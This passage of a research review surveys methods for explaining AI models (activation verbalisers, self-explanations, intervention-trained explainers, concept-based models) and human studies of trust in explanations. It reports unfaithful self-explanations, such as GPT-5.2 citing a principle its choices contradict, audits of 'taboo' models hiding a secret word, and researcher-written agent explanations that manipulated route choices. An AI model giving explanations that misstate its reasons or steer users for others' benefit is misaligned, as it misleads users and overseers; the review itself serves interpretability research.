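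| Fact to recall | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| A food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| A star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage. LIT did significantly better than text alone on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Patchscopes did badly even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and an item counted as correct if any of those answers was right. On a second model, Ministral, the averages were 0.68 for text alone, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

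Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbaliser could be working from the text indirectly. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3, which again scored 0.64 on average. LIT could therefore have recovered the text and answered from its own knowledge, though this does not prove that it did.

### When the two models know different things

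To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They trained the target model, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people. In the first version, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, and LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3 per cent when Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people.

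When given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the verbaliser produced answers that matched the original stereotypes better than the attributes that model had learned. It apparently based its answers on the names.

In a third version, the people and their attributes were all invented, and both methods scored zero on every attribute. This is partly because a verbaliser that has never encountered a made-up dish is unlikely to produce its name. The reverse test does not have this weakness. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the fantasy biographies and used a target model that knew nothing about them, so a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero.

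| Who had learned the facts | LIT, average | Patchscopes, average |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser and target | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. But the scores were no lower when the target model had none of the relevant information. The verbalisers were supplying their own information, which a reader would have wrongly attributed to the target.

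These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions, and they did not include natural language autoencoders. Li and colleagues still consider verbalisers promising but want tests that control for where the knowledge comes from.

Some later tests come closer to this. Researchers have trained "taboo" models to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies autoencoders trained on the original models to 12 of these altered models, so the verbalisers had not been trained on the altered versions. The descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. A verbaliser might still infer the word from hints in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference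 between the altered model's activations and the original's, which should remove much of what both encode about the text. This method recovered the word for most of the models.

Bazzani and Mossing found another kind of hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the document. The activations evidently contained information that the model could not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to it would have little need for the descriptions.

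Predicting behaviour is harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite an earlier study in which several methods that read activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than using the transcript alone to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know what drove an answer.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

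People can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such self-explanations help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it.

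The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 9 of the 30 points still available, or 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent.

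Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
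| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of an explanation's value for prediction came from reasoning that another model could supply without access to the first one.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained its choice by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the four men, so a preference for saving women would fit the two answers better than the stated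 principle.

The average gain was only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas, against 42.8 per cent on predicting diabetes. Mayne and colleagues also tested models that had no clear reason to hide anything. Because the test measures predictions on similar cases, an explanation based on a good proxy feature could score well.

### Training models on the results of interventions

An explanation that has to survive interventions can learn from them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a target model, recorded what happened and trained a copy of the model to predict the results in words. (The first author is a different Li.)

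In one task, they replaced part of the model's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and what it would become. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what would happen without it. This table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right about Qwen3-8B:

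| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made by far the biggest difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint questions, although the researchers had arranged for it to change in about half. After training, Qwen3-8B also explained itself better than Llama explained Qwen3-8B.

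Its advantage may come partly from having activations in a familiar format. In a third task, explainers described the inputs that activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself, which scored 76.2. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

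These tests penalise a description that names the wrong cause, unlike a reconstruction score. The explanations are still wrong often enough that Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking them against experiments when the stakes are high. The training also needs correct answers from such experiments, so it can teach a model to answer only the kinds of question that researchers already know how to test.

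### Building readable variables into the model

All these methods try to explain a model that somebody trained without regard to explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, whose predictions pass through named concepts. They work at Guide Labs. The model has a concept module just before the layer that chooses the next words. For each possible word y, the model's score is a sum:

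score of y = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, such as sport or Mediterranean cuisine, and ρ is a residual that no named concept accounts for. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 3.0, made up of 1.8 from "football", 0.7 from "news report" and a residual of 0.5. Removing "football" at this point would lower the score by exactly 1.8. The explanation gives the correct size of the effect because the model computes its output by adding these same numbers.

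To prepare the concepts, Madsen and colleagues built a system that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, reduced them to more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. The concept module takes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. In experiments at different scales, it made the models slightly worse, but the effect did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the concepts and how much from using less computing power for training.

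A model like this addresses Rudin's objection only in its sum, which is exact. The network that computes how active each concept should be is still opaque. A large residual would also leave much of a prediction unexplained, although a reader could see how large it was.

The names can also be wrong, just as developers could give convincing names to random concept vectors. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sport" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its stated contribution to the output would be exactly right, but a reader would still think only sport had mattered.

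## Experiments with people: understanding gained and trust misplaced

A variable called "sport" that also carries information about gender does harm only if readers take its name at face value. To find out whether readers do this, researchers have shown explanations to volunteers and recorded what happened. Their studies measure four different outcomes:

- *Measured understanding* is how well people answer questions about the model that have a right answer.
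- *Felt understanding* is how well people think they understand the model or its explanation.
- *Stated trust* is how far people say they trust the model.
- *Reliance* is what people do with the model's advice, such as dropping their own answer in favour of the model's.

An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a study of an assistant that explains a model in conversation, distinguishes all four. It tests measured understanding by comparing the three features each person thought most important with SHAP's ranking. A weakness of this test is that it treats the ranking as the truth, although the ranking depends on how SHAP defines an absent feature.

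### Finding faults with LIME

The earliest evidence is favourable. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments in which people used LIME's explanations to deal with a flawed classifier.

In one experiment, two classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The first had learned from the raw messages and relied on accidental patterns in them. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism group. The second had learned from a cleaned version of the messages. The first classifier was more accurate on held-back newsgroup messages, at 94.0 per cent against 88.6, but much less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, at 57.3 per cent against 69.0.

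Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations of at most six words for both classifiers on six documents, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and document selection method was tested with 100 people. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier in every case, and best when they saw LIME's explanations of documents selected to cover many different words. The other classifier had the higher accuracy on the newsgroup data, so choosing by that accuracy would have been a mistake.

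In the next experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Five new people then repeated the process on each of the ten resulting classifiers, producing 50, and five more did so on each of those, producing 250. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in total and made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the about 200 words deleted along an average path through the three rounds, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers.

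These two experiments used classifiers that took words as inputs, so the explanation features were also the model features. They show that people with no training can make good use of a short list of words, but they do not test explanations in features the model does not use.

The third experiment used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the image. The classifier's inputs were activations from an early layer of the Inception network, but LIME explained its predictions in terms of image regions. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, and answered the same questions about the classifier before and after seeing the explanations.

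| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Measured understanding rose and stated trust fell, as it should for a bad classifier. The experiment had no comparison group that simply looked at the pictures twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look, though it's hard to believe that all of it does. A more important limit is that explanations based on image regions could not have revealed a classifier that relied on sepia tones. They could reveal this classifier's reliance on snow because snow fills whole regions of a picture.

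A more recent paper, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compares three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. All three increased clinicians' trust in the model and their understanding of it. They also changed which features the clinicians considered important to a patient's risk, so a misleading explanation might give a clinician false beliefs about medicine as well as about the model.

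### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani had proved that an explanation can match a model's outputs while naming the wrong features. They then tested whether such an explanation would mislead people. They chose bail decisions, in which an American judge must predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime, and recruited 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the rest had some familiarity with it.

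The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should ignore. Race and gender topped the list to ignore, while earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The model was 83 per cent accurate and consisted of a short set of readable rules, so they could also show it to students directly.

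Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race and gender, plus jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
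| An explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row, and the three explanations' fidelity scores were within 1.6 points of one another, so a student who checked the score would have had no warning. The reasons students wrote down were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. All the students had read a notice that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanation left out race and gender trusted the model anyway.

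Each group had only about ten students. If 9.1 per cent means one student in 11 and 70 per cent means seven in ten, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred such experiments. So the effect of leaving out race and gender looks real, though its size is very uncertain. The difference between 70 and 88 per cent is only one or two students, too few to show that naming the desired features increased trust further.

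The design may also have exaggerated the effect. The students had earlier voted on which features to ban, so race and gender were probably on their minds. They read in the question that "state-of-the-art" machine learning had produced the explanation, and every group saw an explanation or a model before answering, so nobody knows how many would have said yes based on the description alone. The single yes-or-no answer also measured only stated trust, since none of the students had to decide a case with the model's help.

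The remaining six students could explore several explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, which is close to the result for students who saw the model itself. Six people are too few to show that exploring several explanations prevents misplaced trust, but the idea is sensible. It depends on a tool that lets people ask about race, and a developer with something to hide could leave out that option.

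### When an accurate explanation names a proxy

In the bail study, the model used race and gender, and the explanation replaced them with other features. A model can also discriminate by using a proxy itself, and then even a perfectly accurate explanation will show only the proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice this kind of discrimination.

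Researchers asked 350 people to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender and arranged the data so that women more often repaid late. Some participants worked with a model that used gender. Others worked with a model that instead used the applicant's university, and the universities included women's colleges. In both groups, each participant saw ten applicants, and the model predicted that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed.

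People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but when it included university, the chart had no significant effect on how fair they thought the model was. In both versions, people who had the chart approved fewer women than people who did not, so their decisions were less equal. Even those who could see the bias followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. People's accuracy improved, but the researchers had built the same bias into the outcomes, so following the model made decisions more accurate.

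After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at a much lower rate. They also told some of those with the university model which colleges were associated with women. Without charts, this full disclosure made people more aware of the unfairness but did not significantly change their decisions. With charts, disclosure improved both awareness and decisions for the university model.

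This complicates the case against explaining a model in features it does not use. The model had no column for gender, so a chart of only its own columns did not show what mattered to anyone checking for discrimination. Readers needed to be told that a named college was attended mostly by women. Presenting gender as an input would have been false, but stating the correlation alongside the true input was accurate and useful.

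Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who predicted occupations from short biographies with help from an AI system whose explanations highlighted words in the biography. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from Texas McCombs, the business school where De-Arteaga works, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the highlighted words concerned gender than when they concerned the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. People suspected bias and reacted to it, but the explanations did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong.

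The gap of 4.5 points is much smaller than the gaps of 60 points or more in the bail study. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the bail study asked people what they would do, while the other measured what they did. People's stated trust in a model may change much more than their behaviour does.

### Misreading accurate explanations

Readers can also draw false conclusions from explanations that are accurate and hide nothing. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people in Britain explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models were simple enough to read directly, and every explanation was accurate, so any false belief had to come from the reader.

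Each participant saw four types of explanation. For each type, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and the explanation gave enough information to determine the truth of only one. One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. It showed which measurement was most important, but not whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed the size of each measurement's influence and not its direction.

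| Type of explanation | Correct on the settled statement |
|---|---|
| A map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% |
| A bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| The smallest change that would reverse the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did best on the unsettled statements when the explanation gave the smallest change, but they were still right only 39 per cent of the time. They did significantly worse with the other three types. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so people had almost no ability to recognise what an explanation left open. The map and the bar chart, which people understood best and rated more favourably, had the widest gaps between scores on settled and unsettled statements. People who scored high on the settled statements did about as badly on the unsettled ones as people who scored low.

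For both the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than people who correctly answered "cannot infer". Someone who relies on how confident a colleague sounds would therefore tend to adopt the wrong interpretation.

A quiz may overstate the problem, because people like to answer questions and choosing "cannot infer" can feel like giving up. The study also used only the models' own features, so it does not show that more understandable features cause more misreading. But explanations translated into such features do leave out more information. A reader who generalised from one "subalpine" patch of forest to all subalpine land, for example, would be making the kind of mistake that Xuan and colleagues observed.

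Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran *HIVE*, a set of 19 studies with 50 people in each. Participants saw a classifier's prediction for a picture of a bird or an everyday object, together with an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers normally hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge.

Across four explanation methods, people found on average 60 per cent of the wrong predictions and about 71 per cent of the right ones convincing, so the explanations helped them only a little in telling the two apart. In a harder task, people saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. One method, GradCAM, is a post-hoc method that colours the areas of a picture that contributed to a prediction. With GradCAM explanations for pictures of birds, people chose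 correctly 71 per cent of the time when the classifier's own top choice was right. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the explanations did not help them catch the classifier's errors.

The 60 per cent figure does not prove that explanations create trust, because people might have believed most of the predictions without them. Nobody judged the predictions without an explanation, since the names were hidden and there would have been nothing to judge.

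The problem extends beyond post-hoc explanations, since the other three methods were classifiers designed to be readable. One of them, ProtoTree, decides by comparing parts of a picture with patches from its training pictures, so its explanation amounts to "this part looks like that one". Participants rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own similarity scores. Although the patches were ordinary pieces of bird photographs and ProtoTree did use them, people could not see the resemblance that its decision depended on.

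Participants nonetheless rated their understanding of the methods at 3.7 on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The rating was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once they had seen their scores. Before they would switch to a classifier without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They were thus willing to give up more accuracy for explanations when the risk was higher, even though the explanations had barely helped them find mistakes.

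### Explanations that change decisions

People's behaviour can change even when an explanation contains no useful information. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people a map with several routes and the travel time for each. Participants chose a route, received a recommendation from an AI agent and then chose again. The agents recommended routes, typically longer ones, that served someone else, such as a shop owner who wants traffic to pass the shop.

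The researchers wrote the agents' explanations themselves, based on findings about what people like in an explanation. The explanations were therefore deceptive in the strict sense, though not all of them contained falsehoods. One agent gave a long, entirely truthful lecture on topics such as road directness and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with slower ones. These two agents changed people's choices more than 43 per cent of the time. An agent that recited formulas changed 15 per cent of choices, and one that flattered the user changed 18 per cent. A final agent gave equally bad advice but only ranked the routes by speed in a table, with no argument, and changed 10.7 per cent of choices.

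Of the 50 people, 44 changed their route at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their car, 40 per cent chose the lecturer and 38 per cent chose the one with the selective comparison, so people preferred the agents that had misled them most. The experiment is limited because nobody had to drive the longer route and there was no model behind the agents. It therefore measures how persuasive an explanation's style is, not the effect of translating a model's features.

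*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports an experiment with a real but crude model, which predicted that black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for every candidate would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that raises trust without a meaningful connection to the model.

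The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a few facts about where the model came from. A second group also saw the model's accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other scores, and short profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but the display included many features that the model ignored.

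The third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two. The researchers' measure of over-reliance, which counts mistakes made by following the model, rose from 75.3 to 89.3 per cent. The third group also reported significantly more trust in the model than the first. Both groups with extra information rated the model's fairness towards different races at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 in the first group. Ratings of gender bias did not differ significantly. Twelve of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. None of the 83 participants worked out how the model made its decisions.

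Correll and colleagues varied the amount of information, and even the first group saw a profile full of irrelevant features. But the experiment is still a reason to be cautious about long, readable lists, because people assumed that the model used the information shown on the screen.

Whether such reliance is harmful depends on whether people follow good advice more readily than bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reported how often people switched from their own answer to an AI system's suggestion, separately for right and wrong suggestions.

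| Participants and type of explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

A good explanation would give a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. Text persuaded beginners almost regardless of whether the suggestion was right. Experienced users were more discerning with text, but with bar charts they followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones.

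*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations written by language models. It defines false trust as the proportion of wrong answers among those that people judged correct. The researchers assigned 25 people to each condition and gave them an incentive to judge accurately. People who read the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer accepted more answers as correct. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. Masters and colleagues similarly recommend that designers help people compare options for themselves instead of arguing for one.

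Lower trust can also be a sign that an explanation is working. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people who better understood a visual explanation of a biased loan model tended to trust the model less, as they should have. It also found that people trusted a model significantly more when they expected it to give them a loan, whether or not the model was fair. A company that measures only whether its explanations raise trust would count the lower trust in the biased model as a failure and would treat the higher trust among people expecting a loan as a success.

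### Varying the features themselves

Most of these experiments varied something other than the choice of explanation features.

| Subject of the study | What the researchers varied | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | Whether people had an explanation | Measured understanding, stated trust |
| Bail | Features named in the explanation | Stated trust |
| Loans | Presence of an explanation, and whether the model used gender or university | Perceived fairness, reliance |
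| Occupations | Words highlighted in the explanation | Perceived fairness, reliance |
| Disease risk | Type of explanation | Measured and felt understanding |
| Birds and objects | Type of explanation | Ability to spot errors, felt understanding |
| Routes | Style of argument | Reliance |
| Bar exam | Amount of information | Reliance, stated trust, measured understanding |

The bail study best isolates the effect of the choice of features, since the model stayed the same and fidelity barely changed. The study of occupations does this almost as well. Neither tested whether people understood the model better with one set of features than with another, which is the main benefit that supporters of easier features promise.

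Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) address that promise more directly in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They avoid translation by building the model from features that people find easy to understand. About 30 people rated each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about whether a person smokes. For each dataset, the researchers then trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable features from a shortlist of eight or nine informative ones. For smoking, the second forest used age and weight in place of two blood tests.

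The explanations were short paragraphs based on SHAP. When 60 people compared explanations side by side and picked the one they understood better, they chose the one with the more understandable features an estimated 64.5 per cent of the time for the telecoms data and 71.5 per cent for the smoking data. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the more understandable features scored only 1.03 and 0.08 points higher, and neither difference was statistically significant. Rossberg and colleagues point out that their rating scale has not been formally validated and that an effect might show up in a larger sample.

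Both tests measured how well people felt they understood, and participants did not have to predict what the model would do. Given Xuan and colleagues' results, it would be unwise to assume that people who prefer an explanation read it correctly. The experiment also changed the model along with the explanation, so it cannot show what happens when only the explanation is made more user-friendly.

Choosing the more understandable features made almost no difference to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for the two classes. The two forests were within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets. Restricting the model to five features lowered accuracy on the smoking data, from 83.1 per cent with all 24 features to about 75.5 per cent for both five-feature forests. It did not lower accuracy on the telecoms data.

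## Field reports from professionals who use the explanations

Professionals who use a model at work find different features easiest to understand, depending on their job. *The Need for Interpretable Features*, by Zytek and colleagues, draws on five settings: child protection, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring.

### The Sibyl study

The child-protection project is the best documented. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who screen reports of suspected abuse to decide which to investigate. A team spends five to ten minutes on each case. The county was introducing a linear model that uses 461 features, such as ages, earlier referrals and court involvement, to predict how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Screeners see the prediction as a score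 from 1 to 20. Several American counties use such scores, including Los Angeles and three in Colorado, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024).

The researchers first watched three teams decide real past cases with only the score to help them. The teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own judgement, and one team wished it knew "how we got to the score".

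The researchers then designed five displays. The main one listed the model's features, which screeners call factors, with a bar for each one's SHAP contribution. The second let screeners change a factor and see how the score changed, the third showed similar past cases, the fourth ranked the factors for the model as a whole, and the fifth showed which values were common at each score. Screeners objected to the similar cases because judging one family by another's history could bias them, so the researchers left that display out of the final test.

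In that test, 13 screeners completed 73 case reviews. They called the factor contributions helpful in 91.8 per cent of the reviews, the common values in 20.5 per cent and the what-if display in 16.4 per cent. They never called the overall ranking helpful.

Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The first version listed all the factors, although many had almost no weight. A child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age bands, so one entry could have a long bar while the other had none. Some factors, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse. The researchers cut the default list to ten factors, merged the entries for age and replaced "true" and "false" with ordinary statements.

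Screeners showed almost no interest in how the model worked. They wanted information about the family they were assessing, in their own terms. That is reasonable for someone with a few minutes per case, but it makes it hard for them to notice an unfaithful explanation. A factor that the model ignored would still look helpful if it was true of the family and relevant to the child's safety. Their most common reason for trusting the model, given in 10 of 41 answers, was that the score agreed with what they already thought, which suggests the same weakness.

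### More abstract or less abstract

People who run online courses want features more abstract than the model's. A model may use hours of video watched and number of homework attempts, but instructors think in terms of "participation". Zytek and colleagues found such concepts the most useful in this setting, provided instructors could see what went into them. They base this on their own experience and earlier literature, so the evidence is weaker than for child protection.

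Security analysts looking for computers infected with a type of malware found the original log of domain lookups more useful than the summary figures the model used, such as the number of failed lookups and how random the names looked. This malware generates a long list of domain names. The attacker can generate the same list and registers one of the names, and the infected computer tries names from the list until it gets through. The analysts have to see which names a computer looked up before they can decide whether it is infected.

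All six clinicians in the heart-surgery project also wanted to check the original records behind a feature. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *VBridge*, worked with them at a Chinese children's hospital on a model that predicts complications after surgery. Its features include the standard deviation and the trend of a patient's heart rate during the operation. Clinicians read heart-rate recordings routinely, but they may not know what a "high" trend implies. One said that checking the records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. The VBridge software therefore links each feature to its source and shows the normal range for similar patients.

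The same clinicians wanted related features grouped, with the mean, standard deviation and trend of the pulse under one heading. So one user may need a more abstract list to find where to look and less abstract data to check what is there.

For satellite engineers, the main problem was telling real measurements from values filled in by software. In *MTV*, Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2021) built a tool with six experts who monitor spacecraft that each send back about 37,000 signals. A program flagged unusual stretches, and the experts discussed whether each stretch needed attention. In one case, a temperature signal had an odd shape when averaged over six-hour periods. An engineer switched to six-minute periods and saw a flat line, because readings were missing and the software had filled the gap by repeating the last valid value. A colleague confirmed this and marked the event as normal.

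Many of the flagged events turned out to have this cause. An explanation that described the odd shape would have been faithful to the program, which did respond to that shape, but it would have led the engineers to look for a fault in the satellite. Because of this experience, Zytek and colleagues advise marking filled-in values.

These preferences follow from what each person does next. An instructor who wants to improve a course needs an overall picture of the students, whereas an analyst or engineer has to check whether a particular alarm is real. A developer who assumes that "human-friendly" always means fewer and broader features would help the instructor but hinder the analyst and the engineer.

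### Properties of an interpretable feature

Because "interpretable" covers such different needs, Zytek and colleagues divide it into separate properties. Six of them concern the reader directly:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The reader knows the words or codes | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing is the most natural one for the reader | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: false" |
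| Understandable | It refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The reader has grounds to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, in a prediction of a car's top speed |
| Trackable | The reader can trace the value to the original data | An average heart rate shown with the recording |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate the value | Total miles driven in a year, from daily mileage |

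Every human-worded feature is readable, and every simulatable feature is trackable, but the reverse does not hold. For example, "test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from a student's grades, but it is not simulatable because it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average. Zytek and colleagues conclude that child-welfare screeners need meaningful, understandable and human-worded features, while the heart clinicians need simulatable ones.

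Developers can add most of these properties after training, through better wording or a link to the data. But whether a feature is meaningful depends on what it measures, so a developer who wants only meaningful features has to choose them before training.

### The missing date of birth

One of Sibyl's bars showed that missing dates of birth for both parents had considerably lowered a child's risk score. A screener objected that this was something "which I can't imagine is protective". The feature was readable and understandable, but the screener saw no reason for it to matter.

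The bar was probably faithful to the model. In a linear model, the usual SHAP contribution of a column is its weight multiplied by the difference between the family's value and the average value. If missing dates lower the score, the column therefore has a negative weight. Among past families with otherwise similar records, those with missing dates had tended to have their children placed in foster care less often.

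Part of the confusion came from the translation. Screeners normally sort facts into "risk factors" and "protective factors", so the researchers used these terms in place of "positive" and "negative" contributions. The new terms were more natural, but they changed the meaning. A negative contribution lowers the model's score, but calling it "protective" suggests that something keeps the child safe, which missing information in a file cannot do.

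A plausible reason for the pattern is that agencies know less about parents they have rarely dealt with, and families with little history are less likely to lose a child. The pattern could also come from how one office happened to fill in its forms, in which case the model would make mistakes when the office changed its habits. It isn't possible to tell from the bar alone which reason is correct.

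Deleting the bar would have satisfied the screener but made the explanation worse. Suppose that earlier referrals raise a child's predicted risk by 0.10, the missing dates lower it by 0.15, and nothing else matters. Without the bar for the missing dates, the screener would see a below-average score and a single factor raising it, and could not tell why the score was low or that it depended on a gap in the records.

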